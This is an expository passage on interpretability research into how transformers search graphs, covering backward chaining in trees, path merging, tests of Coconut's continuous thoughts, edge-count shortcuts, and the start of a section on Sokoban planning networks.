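Most of the evidence that DT-Net fills dead ends comes from its outputs. Two research groups have traced how information moves from layer to layer in transformers trained on graphs as they compute a path. Both found networks that join short stretches of path into longer ones, but one group's tests rule out more alternative explanations than the other's.

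### Backward chaining in trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in binary trees. Each tree had 16 nodes, and the goal was always a leaf, a node without children. The prompt listed the edges in shuffled order, then the goal and the root, and the network wrote out the path from root to goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right in 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. By the researchers' formula there are about 2 × 10²⁰ such trees, so memorisation can't explain this accuracy. As in a maze without loops, only one path leads to the goal, so correct answers don't reveal which algorithm the network uses.

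The network starts from the goal, which avoids most of the choices at forks. In the first layer, the attention head copies each edge's parent onto the token for that edge's child, and copies the goal onto the final token, where the network will predict the next node. In each later layer, the head finds the edge whose child is the node most recently copied to the final token, then copies that edge's parent there. Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads deduction heads and the process backward chaining.

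Suppose the correct path is R, T, U, G and the network is at the root R. The final token receives G in the first layer, U in the second, T in the third and R in the fourth. T is the node just below R, so the network outputs T. The network has five layers after the first, so it can climb five edges.

In a tree, each node has at most one parent, so BFS and DFS would take identical steps when searching backwards from the goal. The experiment can show that the network searches backwards, but not how it would order its choices if a node had several parents.

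A probe could read both ends of an edge from the child's token after the first layer, with an F1 score of 1.00, against 0.11 before it. (The F1 score is 1 for a perfect probe and falls with both misses and false detections.) To test the climbing itself, the researchers used causal scrubbing, which replaces part of a hidden state with its counterpart from another run where, according to the hypothesis, it means the same thing. An interchange intervention usually predicts a changed answer, while causal scrubbing predicts that nothing changes. If the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal, its output should be replaceable by its output on any other tree with the same node in that place. The score is

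recovered performance = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L is the prediction error of the scrubbed network, of random guessing and of the intact network. For goals up to five edges away, the network recovered close to 100%.

A head that had no effect on the output would also pass this test. But each layer has only one head, and information about the tree can reach the final token only through attention, so at least one of the heads must affect the output. On longer paths, the same swaps in the last two layers made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, which shows that these heads affect the output there and do something other than climb the tree.

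### Deep trees and the rule about leaves

When the goal is more than five edges away, the network also uses tokens whose content the task does not need, such as commas, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. At each one, the network starts at a node and climbs from it, in parallel with the others and without access to the goal, which comes later in the prompt. If the final token holds the path from B through C to G, and a register token holds the path from A through E to B, the network can join them at B and jump several edges at once. The starting node depends mainly on the register token's position. For example, the token at position 36 usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the prompt.

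A probe recovered these partial paths after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers then replaced the register tokens' hidden states with those from other trees. This had no effect for goals up to four edges away, hardly any at five, and a large effect beyond that, as the hypothesis predicts. But the network's predictions on long paths did not depend entirely on the register tokens.

A simple rule accounts for some of the rest. If the goal is several edges away, the next node cannot be a leaf, so the network gives higher scores to children that have children of their own. Suppose the path has reached P, whose children are X, which has one child, and Y, a leaf. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those leaving P, and each of these edges raises its parent's score and lowers its child's. If every effect had size 1, X would gain 1 and Y would stay at 0. A leaf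 elsewhere would lose 1, and a node elsewhere with one child would gain 1 and lose 1. A further effect lowers the scores of nodes already on the path. X therefore scores highest, although the network has not checked that X leads to the goal.

This guess works well on long paths in small trees. A path of ten edges uses 11 of the 16 nodes, which leaves five for the side branches, so a wrong child is often a leaf.

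With the rule included, causal scrubbing recovered most of the performance at all path lengths. But this version of the test left in place everything that the last two heads take from the register tokens and from the child tokens of edges, so it is much weaker evidence about deep trees than the original test is about shallow ones. The analysis also covered only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the network was trained on shuffled lists. Preliminary checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

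This network, whose behaviour motivated Yang and colleagues' proof about tree paths, is not the only one that searches from the goal. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a backward mechanism in a two-layer transformer trained on star-shaped graphs, and similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer model.

### Path merging in general graphs

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) used directed graphs without cycles, in which a node can have several parents and several children. The network had six layers with one attention head each, and every token could attend to every other. Given a graph of up to 41 nodes and a start and goal node, it had to output only the next node on a path to the goal.

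They measure a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, roughly the number of steps a search must take from the start to determine which neighbour is the correct next step. If the start has only one neighbour, the lookahead is 1, however far away the goal is.

They hypothesize that the network searches from all nodes at once. Each node's token holds the set of nodes reachable from it within some number of steps. In every layer, the token uses attention to copy the set held by a node at the edge of its own set, then merges the two. The table shows how this would work on a chain of eight nodes, 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8.

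| Layer or step | BFS from node 1: frontier | Path merging: node 1 copies from | Path merging: set held at node 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 2 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| 5 | 6 | | |
| 6 | 7 | | |
| 7 | 8 | | |

In layer 3, for example, the set for node 1 contains nodes 1, 2 and 3, and the set for node 3 contains nodes 3, 4 and 5, so their union contains nodes 1 to 5. Breadth-first search needs seven steps to reach node 8.

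On this chain, path merging covers one edge, then two, four and eight, the same distances as repeated doubling. Textbook repeated doubling starts with the table of edges, while the network has to assemble that table in its first layer. Repeated doubling also tries every possible midpoint for every pair of nodes. In a graph with many branches, if a token copies from only one node per layer, its set could miss nodes that are within range.

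The same procedure can run in reverse, with each token holding the nodes from which its own node can be reached. One trained network seems to do this. In 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9, each node on the path copied mostly from the node one place earlier in layers 1 and 2, two places earlier in layer 3 and four places earlier in layer 4. These are the distances in the table with the direction reversed. A second network, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, appeared to merge backwards in layers 1 and 4 and forwards in layers 2 and 3. Saparov and colleagues suggest the direction may depend on the random starting weights, but the two networks also had different training data.

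### The reconstruction method

The researchers built a separate diagram of the computation for each input, in five steps:

1. They ran the network normally and recorded its hidden states, attention weights and output scores.
2. In the last layer, they changed each of the final token's attention weights, first to zero and then to a large value. If either change lowered the score of the network's original answer by more than 0.4, they marked that attention operation as important. They tried large values because a token sometimes attends to every token except one, and the exception carries the information.
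3. They made the same changes in the earlier layers. An operation counted as important if it affected the answer or an important operation in the last layer.
4. For each important operation, they looked for the parts of the input it depended on. They replaced one node's label with an unused label, or erased the position of one token, and checked whether the match between the two tokens involved in the operation changed. They held the earlier attention weights fixed so that changes elsewhere would not confuse the result.
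5. They worked forward from the input, where each token contains only its own label and position. If two tokens already contained everything an operation depended on, the operation counted as explainable, and the receiving token gained the relevant information from both. Finally, they removed operations that did not lead to the output.

Steps 2 to 4 use interventions, so the resulting diagram describes more than the information a probe could decode. They also don't require a guess about the algorithm, whereas causal scrubbing starts from a hypothesis. The method is impractical for large models because of the number of attention weights to consider for every input, which is already 98,304 with six layers and an input of 128 tokens.

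### What an "explained" input establishes

Saparov and colleagues then kept only the attention operations that merged two sets or copied from nodes reachable from the start or the goal. They counted an input as explained if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carried information from that node's token in the first layer to the final token in the last layer. They tested 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead in each set of graphs. Path merging explained almost all inputs in the trained networks, but they did not find it with this method in a network with random weights.

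The comparison with the untrained network shows that the method does not find path merging in just any pattern of attention. The method might still find path merging in a network that solves the task another way. A trained network known to use a different algorithm would have been a stricter control.

Discarding the operations that fit neither category favours the hypothesis. A network could merge sets and also use a shortcut, such as preferring nodes with many edges, and the shortcut would not count as evidence against the hypothesis. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), an analysis of a circuit in GPT-2 small, proposed that a circuit should perform the task as well as the whole model, contain everything the model uses for it, and contain nothing irrelevant. Classifying an input as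 explained does not establish that the reconstructed circuit meets any of these standards. One test would be to disable the discarded operations and see whether the merges alone still produce the right answer.

The criterion also does not specify how the network chooses the next node once the required information about every node on the path has reached the final token.

The test also counts merges that add only a single node, so a network that extended every set by one edge per layer, in effect running BFS from all nodes in parallel, could pass on short paths. Long paths are harder to explain this way. Even with a search from each end, six layers at one edge per layer would cover only about 12 edges, and the network handled lookaheads of up to 20.

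Saparov and colleagues found that well below 100% of merges were maximal, meaning that they joined the largest sets available at that layer. Their explanation is that training gives the network no reason to make maximal merges, because six layers of perfect doubling would cover 32 edges, more than any problem that fits in the input requires.

The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not larger ones. Strict doubling would have covered 16 edges by the fifth layer. The evidence therefore favours path merging, in which merging sets extends the search by more than one edge per layer, over strict doubling.

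An interchange intervention could test the hypothesis more directly. Suppose the start has two neighbours, b and c, and only b leads to the goal in one graph, while only c does in another. If the network stores forward sets, replacing c's set in the first graph with its set from the second should make c look like a valid choice. Replacing b's set as well should change the answer from b to c.

### How the training graphs affected the result

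The network learned a general search method only when its training graphs required one. In ordinary random graphs, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2 and almost never above 6. A network trained on these graphs did badly on longer searches, even at a lookahead of 5, which occasionally appeared in its training data.

Saparov and colleagues therefore built what they call a balanced distribution. They made a path of the required length from start to goal, then added other branches from the start that were at least as long. Extra nodes and edges prevented the network from identifying the start or the right branch by counting edges. A network trained on these graphs, with all lookaheads equally common, was nearly perfect on every test set. A network trained on star-shaped graphs, in which separate chains lead out from the start, did reasonably well on the balanced graphs and worse on the ordinary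 random graphs.

Whether a network learns to search also depends on how it sees the answers during training. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) studied star-shaped graphs on which a network trained in the standard way for language models does no better than guessing among the arms. The network must write out the arm that ends at the goal, but only the first node after the centre requires a search. At every later step, training supplies the correct previous node, so the network can find the next one by looking up a single edge. Hiding some of those nodes during training made the task learnable, because the network then had to reconstruct several edges at a time and could learn the full search from smaller versions of it. Brinkmann and colleagues' trees may provide practice on smaller searches without hiding any nodes, since a path can have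 forks both near the goal and far from it.

### Larger graphs and written DFS steps

Even with balanced data, Saparov and colleagues found that training became less reliable as the graphs grew. They trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, using 236 million examples. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero on the largest graphs. With graphs of up to 31 nodes, making the network larger sped up early training but had no clear effect on the time needed to find the full solution. The same difficulty appeared in a version closer to current language models, in which tokens attend only to earlier ones.

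In one experiment, learning to search became harder as the graphs grew, even though the network wrote out the steps, which spreads the search over many passes. The network received the graph and the nodes that a DFS had visited so far, and had to give the next node. The researchers accepted any move that a valid DFS could make. Three layers were enough to learn this task at every graph size they tried. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total.

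Long backtracks were a separate problem because they are rare in random graphs. Inserting blank tokens at random between the visited nodes during training taught the network to backtrack further, but did not solve the problem with larger graphs.

Another experiment divided each step in two. The network first selected a visited node that still had an unvisited child, and then named such a child. It selected nodes well but named children poorly in large graphs, although naming a child looks like the easier half. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a single layer must be very large to perform the step, and this requirement comes from naming the child. But the networks in this experiment had four layers, so a lack of depth does not explain the failure.

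The DFS experiments test how easily a network learns to continue a search that someone else has specified. Saparov and colleagues did not reconstruct the circuits of these networks, so the results are not evidence that a transformer runs DFS internally.

### What later work changed

In 2024, Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training would not teach future transformers to search robustly, though they did not rule out that much larger models might learn to. They also suggested curricula and looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Several later studies have shown that the effect of scale depends on the task, the data and how many times the network can repeat its computation.

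In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) found that larger models learned better on grid graphs but saw no comparable gain on graphs made of many separate chains. Each network had to store one fixed graph in its weights and received only two nodes in the prompt. On a grid, a network can tell whether one node leads to another by comparing their coordinates, so the improvement on grids does not show that larger models learn to search a new graph better.

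Training data can matter more than model size. Ye and colleagues fixed the failure on separate chains by removing training graphs whose routes were too long, while adding layers did not fix it. Training graphs that are too easy also cause problems. A one-layer model that could in theory handle three-step routes failed on them when its training graphs had no routes longer than two steps.

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested large models that write out their reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 found correct paths in 99% and 96% of problems from an older benchmark, but the average lookahead there was below 2. On new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, accuracy fell abruptly beyond a certain point. Stronger models have since replaced both, so the point at which they failed is weak evidence about current systems. The experiment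 shows that models can score highly on large graphs when the problems need very little search.

Repeating a transformer's layers helps it find longer routes, within limits. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a fixed-depth transformer trained on routes of one to five steps reached 77% accuracy on six-step routes and fell to chance on eight-step routes. A model that repeated its layers solved routes of up to eight steps.

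In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified attention block in which each repetition triples the distance covered. They trained it with three repetitions on chains of four nodes. On graphs made of two 16-node chains, it identified every connection correctly with six repetitions but failed with fewer or more. Information doesn't reach the far end of a chain if there are too few repetitions, and if there are too many, a small bias from training builds up until the network reports connections between the separate chains. A correct doubling algorithm would not make this second error, because further rounds don't change its table once it has found every connection.

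## Whether continuous thoughts carry a search frontier

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), a method for training a model to reason in continuous thoughts, which are hidden states fed back in as input. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way and argued that one continuous thought can hold several branches of a search at once, letting the model perform breadth-first search (BFS). Zhu and colleagues later proved that a two-layer transformer can do this, but the proof doesn't show whether trained models do.

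The main evidence comes from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes a directed graph in sentences of the form "Every lempus is a rorpus", and the model must decide which of two categories a named individual belongs to. This means finding which of two nodes can be reached from the individual's node, in 3 to 6 steps. Training starts with written solutions. At stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps and the model learns to write the rest, until six thoughts have replaced them all. Nothing in the training specifies what a thought should contain.

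Coconut answered 97.0% of the puzzles correctly, while GPT-2 with written reasoning answered 77.5%. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), a later analysis of the method, closely reproduced both results, at 96.3% and 77.7%.

### What the probabilities measure

Hao and colleagues interrupted the model after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words, and recorded the probability of each node it might write next. In one puzzle, the starting node had four children. After one thought, the most probable child was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts, the most probable grandchild, at 0.87, was "rorpus", which is reached through a different child. A greedy search would have continued from lempus. Over the whole test set, the probability was spread over several candidates after the first thought and more concentrated after the second.

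This is weak evidence for BFS. BFS does not rank the nodes on its frontier, so after two steps in the nine-cell maze it treats the frontier nodes C, E and G equally. A model that gives one grandchild a probability of 0.87 has ranked the candidates or dropped most of them. Hao and colleagues call the probabilities an implicit value function, which BFS does not have. Even on their interpretation, the process is closer to a search that scores and prunes its branches than to BFS.

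A model that doesn't search could produce the same numbers. If it predicts the next step from a superficial cue and the cue fits several candidates, it will divide its probability between them. The model also still has access to the graph in the prompt when it continues in words, so the probabilities do not show what the thought contains. Training can even reward the spread directly. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* includes a comparison model that is trained to output, after s thoughts, a random node s + 1 steps from the start. It does best by dividing its probability equally among those nodes, however it finds them.

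### The same pattern without continuous thoughts

Unlike ordinary training, Coconut uses continuous thoughts and a curriculum that gradually removes written steps. Hao and colleagues tested the two separately on ProsQA.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Curriculum and continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 97.0% |
| Curriculum, with pause tokens in place of the thoughts | 96.6% |
| Curriculum, with nothing in place of the thoughts | 95.5% |
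| Continuous thoughts without the curriculum | 76.1% |
| Questions and answers only | 76.7% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the curriculum. A pause token is the same learned vector every time. The model can compute at that position, but it does not feed the result back as the next input.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated the probability measurements on a pause-token model trained with Coconut's curriculum. That model showed the same supposed signature of BFS, with the probability of correct nodes rising from the first thought to the second. They also trained a version of Coconut that kept the continuous thoughts but drew examples from other stages of the curriculum 30% of the time. This version showed the reverse pattern, with the probability on the frontier high at first and lower at the next depth, yet it answered 96.0%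 of the puzzles correctly, compared with 98.0% for standard Coconut. The signature therefore depends more on the training schedule than on the feedback of hidden states, and a model can solve the puzzles well without it.

Their measurements also weaken the claim that the thoughts hold several branches. The total probability on the frontier closely followed the probability on nodes that lead to the goal, whereas a superposition should also keep substantial probability on the branches that don't.

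### Answers that do not depend on the thoughts

If the thoughts carry out the search, removing or corrupting them should lower accuracy. Four groups tested this on fine-tuned models, which had learned ordinary language before the Coconut training: Aswal and colleagues; Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (*The Illusion of Superposition?*, 2026); Dilgren and Wiegreffe (*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, 2026); and Cui, Dai and colleagues (*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, 2026). The table gives their results for Coconut on ProsQA.

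| Study | Model | Change to the thoughts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | GPT-2 | Removed | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | Removed | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Aswal and colleagues | GPT-2 | Removed | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | GPT-2 | Replaced by the average thought | 98.0% | 98.0% |
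| Cui and colleagues | GPT-2 | Swamped by noise | 97.8% | 89.0% |
| Cui and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Swamped by noise | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The noise was roughly a hundred times as large as the thoughts. When Cui and colleagues added it to the last token of a written solution, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 81.0% to zero. The noise also lowered the accuracy of CoLaR, a method that trains each thought to match an average of several written tokens. With Llama, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 60.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The test can therefore detect a model that relies on its thoughts.

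Dilgren and Wiegreffe also controlled for training data by training each model to answer in three ways: directly, after written reasoning, and after continuous thoughts. On ProsQA, GPT-2 scored 94.2% with Coconut's continuous thoughts, 94.2% when it answered directly, and 88.2% with written reasoning.

A model might use its thoughts when they are present and another mechanism when they are missing. Aswal and colleagues tested for this with activation patching, copying internal states from one puzzle to another with a different answer. Copying the states at the prompt's tokens largely reproduced the first puzzle's output, while copying the states at the thoughts had no effect. But on arithmetic problems, copying all the thoughts together had a strong effect on Coconut, and removing them reduced its accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%.

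To find when the answer appears, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the hidden state at every step, which gives a probability for each node. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next node was the most probable until the final step, when the goal became the most probable. In fine-tuned Coconut, the goal was the most probable node from the beginning. They concluded that the model finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from thought to thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe similarly reinterpret the original probability plots, in which the top-ranked candidate was the model's final answer.

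This evidence doesn't rule out a search during that single pass. GPT-2 has twelve layers, and the six-layer networks studied by Brinkmann and colleagues and by Saparov and colleagues traced paths of comparable length before producing any output. If fine-tuned Coconut searches, it probably does so while processing the prompt. It could equally be using a shortcut in the puzzles.

### When the model stops writing the remaining steps

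The original measurement relied on the model continuing its reasoning in words after a few thoughts. Cui and colleagues found that a fully trained Coconut, when given fewer thoughts than usual, often skips the remaining steps and writes the final answer at once. They suggest that the later stages of training, in which few or no written steps remain, overwrite what the model learned earlier.

To restore the behaviour, they mixed examples from earlier stages into the later ones. This also raised GPT-2's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems from 34.1% to 41.1%. They then tested for BFS on these problems, where the model does use its thoughts. For each number of thoughts, they had the model finish in words 100 times with random sampling and counted the different next steps it produced.

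| Steps completed | Different next steps after thoughts | Different next steps after written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.75 | 3.68 |
| 2 | 20.38 | 3.31 |
| 3 | 20.00 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 17.22 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 15.84 | 1.27 |

Continuous thoughts leave many more possibilities open than written steps do, though the number later declines. Cui and colleagues argue that this decline shows the model pruning branches, because the number should keep growing under BFS. But a BFS frontier can also shrink. In the nine-cell maze, it has two, three, two and then one cell. The stronger objection to interpreting the thoughts as BFS is that an arithmetic problem gives the model no explicit graph to explore, so many different continuations may simply reflect uncertainty about the calculation.

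The extra possibilities did little to improve accuracy. After one thought, at least one of the 100 attempts was correct on 82.3% of problems, against 62.2% after one written step, but the most common answer was correct about 44% of the time in both cases. After five steps, the most common answer was correct less often with thoughts (39.4%) than with written steps (43.6%).

### Models trained from scratch

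The results change when a model learns the task from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. With two layers, accuracy was 94.5% with thoughts and 13.8% without them. With twelve layers, the same number as GPT-2, it was 91.2% with thoughts and 34.1% without them. At intermediate steps, the correct next node was usually the most probable, but other neighbours kept a noticeable share of the probability. In a similar two-layer model, Zhu and colleagues had found that the thoughts matched the vectors of reachable nodes better than those of unreachable ones, as their construction predicts.

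The fall to 13.8% may have occurred because removing all the thoughts made the model answer a different question. During training, it had learned to name the i-th node on the path after i thoughts. Without thoughts, it was probably naming nodes other than the two candidates, since guessing between them would be right half the time. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) shows how this kind of test can mislead. Replacing a chess model's thoughts with noise or a fixed vector made no difference to how often its moves were legal, but replacing them with zeros cut the share of legal moves to 9% or less. The test with zeros alone would have suggested that the content of the thoughts mattered.

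Width also made a large difference. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768 numbers per hidden state reached 96.0%. Another, with twelve layers and 320 numbers per hidden state, reached 72.4% and lost only 2.4 points without its continuous thoughts. This fits superposition, which needs enough dimensions to represent many nodes distinctly, although narrow models may be worse for other reasons.

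It is less clear why pretraining should matter. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict the next word makes it commit to one word in its last layers. When they gave the language model Pythia-1B equal mixtures of several words as input, its output concentrated on a few words, and this tendency grew gradually over pretraining. But a small model trained first on written solutions and then on continuous thoughts still showed signs of superposition, so training on words cannot be the whole explanation.

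### Five variants of one transformer

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, provide the most detailed evidence for search in continuous thoughts. They trained five variants of a four-layer transformer from scratch on the same 400,000 ProsQA-type puzzles. The reachable candidate was 3 to 6 hops (edges) from the start in training and 7 to 12 in the main test.

| Variant | Between question and answer | Available when it answers |
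|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Prompt |
| Chain-of-thought | Writes out the shortest path | Prompt and written path |
| Pause-token | Six copies of one learned vector | Prompt and pause positions |
| Full-latent | Six continuous thoughts | Prompt and thoughts |
| Bottleneck-latent | Six continuous thoughts | Thoughts only |

On puzzles of familiar length, both latent variants were almost perfect, the pause-token variant was close behind, and the direct variant was the weakest. On longer puzzles, the bottleneck variant did slightly better than the full-latent one. The pause-token and direct variants did clearly worse than both, and the variant that wrote out its reasoning did worst.

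The latent variants learned from final answers alone, without a curriculum. Hao and colleagues had tried this without success. Starting from random weights may have helped, and so may having more data than the original ProsQA, which has only 17,886 training puzzles.

### Shortcuts based on counting edges

The training puzzles contain clues that make search unnecessary. In graphs generated like ProsQA's, the correct candidate tends to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one. The correct first step tends to lead to a node with fewer incoming and more outgoing edges than the alternatives.

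To find out which variants used these clues, Cheng and Zhang built pairs of puzzles with the same solution. In one puzzle of each pair, they redirected one or two irrelevant edges to the correct candidate. In the other, the same edges pointed to the wrong candidate. This strongly affected the accuracy of the direct and pause-token variants, but affected the latent ones much less. A second set of pairs varied the edges around the possible first steps, which strongly affected only the chain-of-thought variant. It tended to choose the first step with the more favourable edge count, even though it had been trained on correct paths.

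The clues also complicate the test on longer puzzles. Cheng and Zhang generated those graphs by a different method, in which both candidates have one incoming edge. A variant that compared the candidates' incoming edges would therefore fail even if it could handle the extra length. Its failure shows that it had not learned a general search, but not how far it could search.

The original Coconut models may have used the same clues, which would explain how they could answer without continuous thoughts. Cheng and Zhang did not test pretrained models, so this remains a guess.

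### Comparing thoughts with frontiers

Cheng and Zhang used representational similarity analysis to compare each variant's hidden states with search frontiers. The analysis measures whether puzzles with similar frontiers also have similar hidden states, so unlike a probe, it doesn't have to learn how to translate a hidden state into a set of nodes.

Suppose the frontiers of three puzzles after two steps are {a, b}, {a, c} and {d, e}. The first two share a node, and neither shares one with the third. If the second thought carries the frontier, the second thoughts for the first two puzzles should resemble each other more than either resembles the third puzzle's. With many puzzles, the researchers measure how much each pair differs in its frontiers at depth d and in its hidden states at step t. They calculate the rank correlation between the two lists of differences, which is high if sorting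 the pairs by either difference gives nearly the same order. Repeating this for every d and t gives a grid of correlations.

A forward search should produce a diagonal band in the grid, because deeper frontiers should match later thoughts. Cheng and Zhang measured this with a score they call diagonality:

diagonality = (S_forward − S_fixed) / (S_best − S_fixed)

They first convert the correlations at each depth to ranks between 0 and 1. S_best is the sum of the highest ranks at each depth. S_fixed is the highest total possible using one step for all depths, and S_forward is the highest total possible when the chosen step can stay the same or move later as depth increases. The score is 1 if depths 1, 2 and 3 match thoughts 1, 2 and 4 best, and 0 if they all match the same thought best. It doesn't measure how strong the correlations are.

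The bottleneck variant had the highest and most consistent score, followed by the full-latent variant. The direct and pause-token variants showed almost no progression. A similar comparison with a backward search from both candidates found no consistent pattern in any variant.

Each frontier in this analysis contains every node that can be reached by exactly d edges, including nodes that BFS would already have visited by a shorter route. With edges r→a, r→b and a→b, the frontiers from r are {a, b} and then {b}, whereas the second BFS frontier would be empty because b had already been visited. Cheng and Zhang describe the thoughts as holding the set of reachable nodes, but they did not compare the thoughts with the cumulative set of nodes reached so far, which is what the thoughts hold in Zhu and colleagues' construction. Like a probe, the analysis cannot show that the model uses the information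 found in the thoughts.

### Transplanting thoughts between graphs

To test whether the model uses this information, Cheng and Zhang moved thoughts between puzzles that differ at one depth. They created this difference by swapping the destinations of two edges at that depth, one on the path to the correct candidate and one on a separate chain. The example below shows a swap at depth 2.

```
Original:  r→a→b→A     s→c→e→B
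Altered:   r→a→e→B     s→c→b→A
```

In the altered puzzle, the start r leads to B instead of A, although every node has as many edges as before. An interchange intervention can move a whole thought from the altered run to the original one. Suppose the model searches forward one edge per thought. The first thought then holds a in both puzzles, so moving it should change nothing. The second thought holds b in the original puzzle and e in the altered one, so after moving it, the search should continue from e along the original graph's edge to B, and the answer should change.

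If the model searches forward, a transplant should start to work at a later thought when the exchange is deeper. If the model had found its answer before the first thought and only carried it forward, transplants would start to work at the same thought at every depth. In 8-hop puzzles, the bottleneck variant showed the pattern expected of a forward search. The pattern was less clear in the full-latent variant and absent in the pause-token variant.

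The full-latent variant most resembles Coconut, but the best evidence for search in continuous thoughts comes from the bottleneck variant. In that variant, the answer can depend on the graph only through the thoughts, so the design forces them to carry whatever the model has computed.

### A circuit of eight components

The bottleneck variant has four layers, each with four attention heads and one feedforward part, for a total of 20 components. Cheng and Zhang removed components one at a time from the steps that produce each new thought, replacing each component's output with its average. They stopped with eight components left, when removing any more would have reduced agreement with the full model's choices below 90% or made the difference between the candidates' scores too inaccurate.

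On 7- to 12-hop puzzles not used in the pruning, this circuit's answer matched the full model's 90.9% of the time. Agreement was 55.8% when eight random components were kept instead, and 52.7% when only the eight selected ones were removed, both close to chance. The circuit also preserved the effect of transplants. For exchanges at depth 4, they raised the share of altered answers by up to 63.9 points in the circuit and 69.9 points in the full model.

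One attention head in the last layer appears to look up edges. Changing an edge's source affected the answer mainly through the head's keys, and changing its target did so mainly through the values. The head therefore matches the current thought against the edges' sources and retrieves their targets, as in the second layer of Zhu and colleagues' construction. The feedforward part of the same layer helps turn the retrieved nodes into the next thought.

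Three heads in that layer compare the thought with the candidates. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the heads' queries with those from a search that began at the start of the other chain, the correct candidate's score fell relative to the wrong one's. Changing the heads' keys so that each candidate appeared to be in the other's place in the graph had the same effect. Making both changes restored the difference, as expected if the heads check whether the search and the candidate belong to the same chain.

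### What a "soft" search leaves of BFS

A search that advanced one hop per thought could not reach a candidate 12 hops away in six thoughts. Cheng and Zhang call the bottleneck variant's procedure a "soft" search because a single thought can cover more than one hop. The bottleneck variant kept its accuracy on long puzzles with five or seven thoughts instead of six, whereas the full-latent variant did worse with five and the pause-token variant did worse with seven.

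This rules out BFS with one thought per step. The remaining claim is that information about reachability spreads outward from the start over successive thoughts and the model uses it to choose the answer. A researcher could still call this BFS by counting each thought as several expansions of the frontier, but the number of expansions per thought would have to vary, and nobody has identified the separate expansions within a thought.

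Another algorithm could produce the same results. The pruning left the processing of the prompt intact, and a four-layer transformer can combine edges during that processing, as the path-merging networks of Saparov and colleagues appear to do. If the token for an edge already contains nodes two or three hops further on, a single lookup would advance the search by several hops, and the search would combine path merging with forward expansion. Altering two consecutive edges in the prompt's hidden states, one at a time, could show whether the head retrieves a distant node directly or goes through the node in between.

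The transplants also don't show how many branches a thought holds, because they replace the whole thought at once. To show that a thought holds a frontier, an experimenter would have to remove one node from it and find that the model loses only the routes through that node.

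## Plans inside Sokoban networks

Networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban keep a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Researchers can therefore change a plan one square at a time, which allows finer experiments than transplanting whole thoughts.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The standard levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in a playing area of 8 × 8 squares.

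*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent convolutional network for games like Sokoban. The version later researchers examined has three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. It keeps its hidden state from one move to the next.

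The training is model-free, meaning that the network has no built-in model of the game for simulating moves. It learns from rewards: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step. After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels. A large conventional convolutional network solved 96%, and an adapted version of Tamar and colleagues' value iteration network solved 56%. Built-in value iteration over the squares of a board suits an agent that only has to walk to a goal, but in Sokoban the positions of the boxes matter too.

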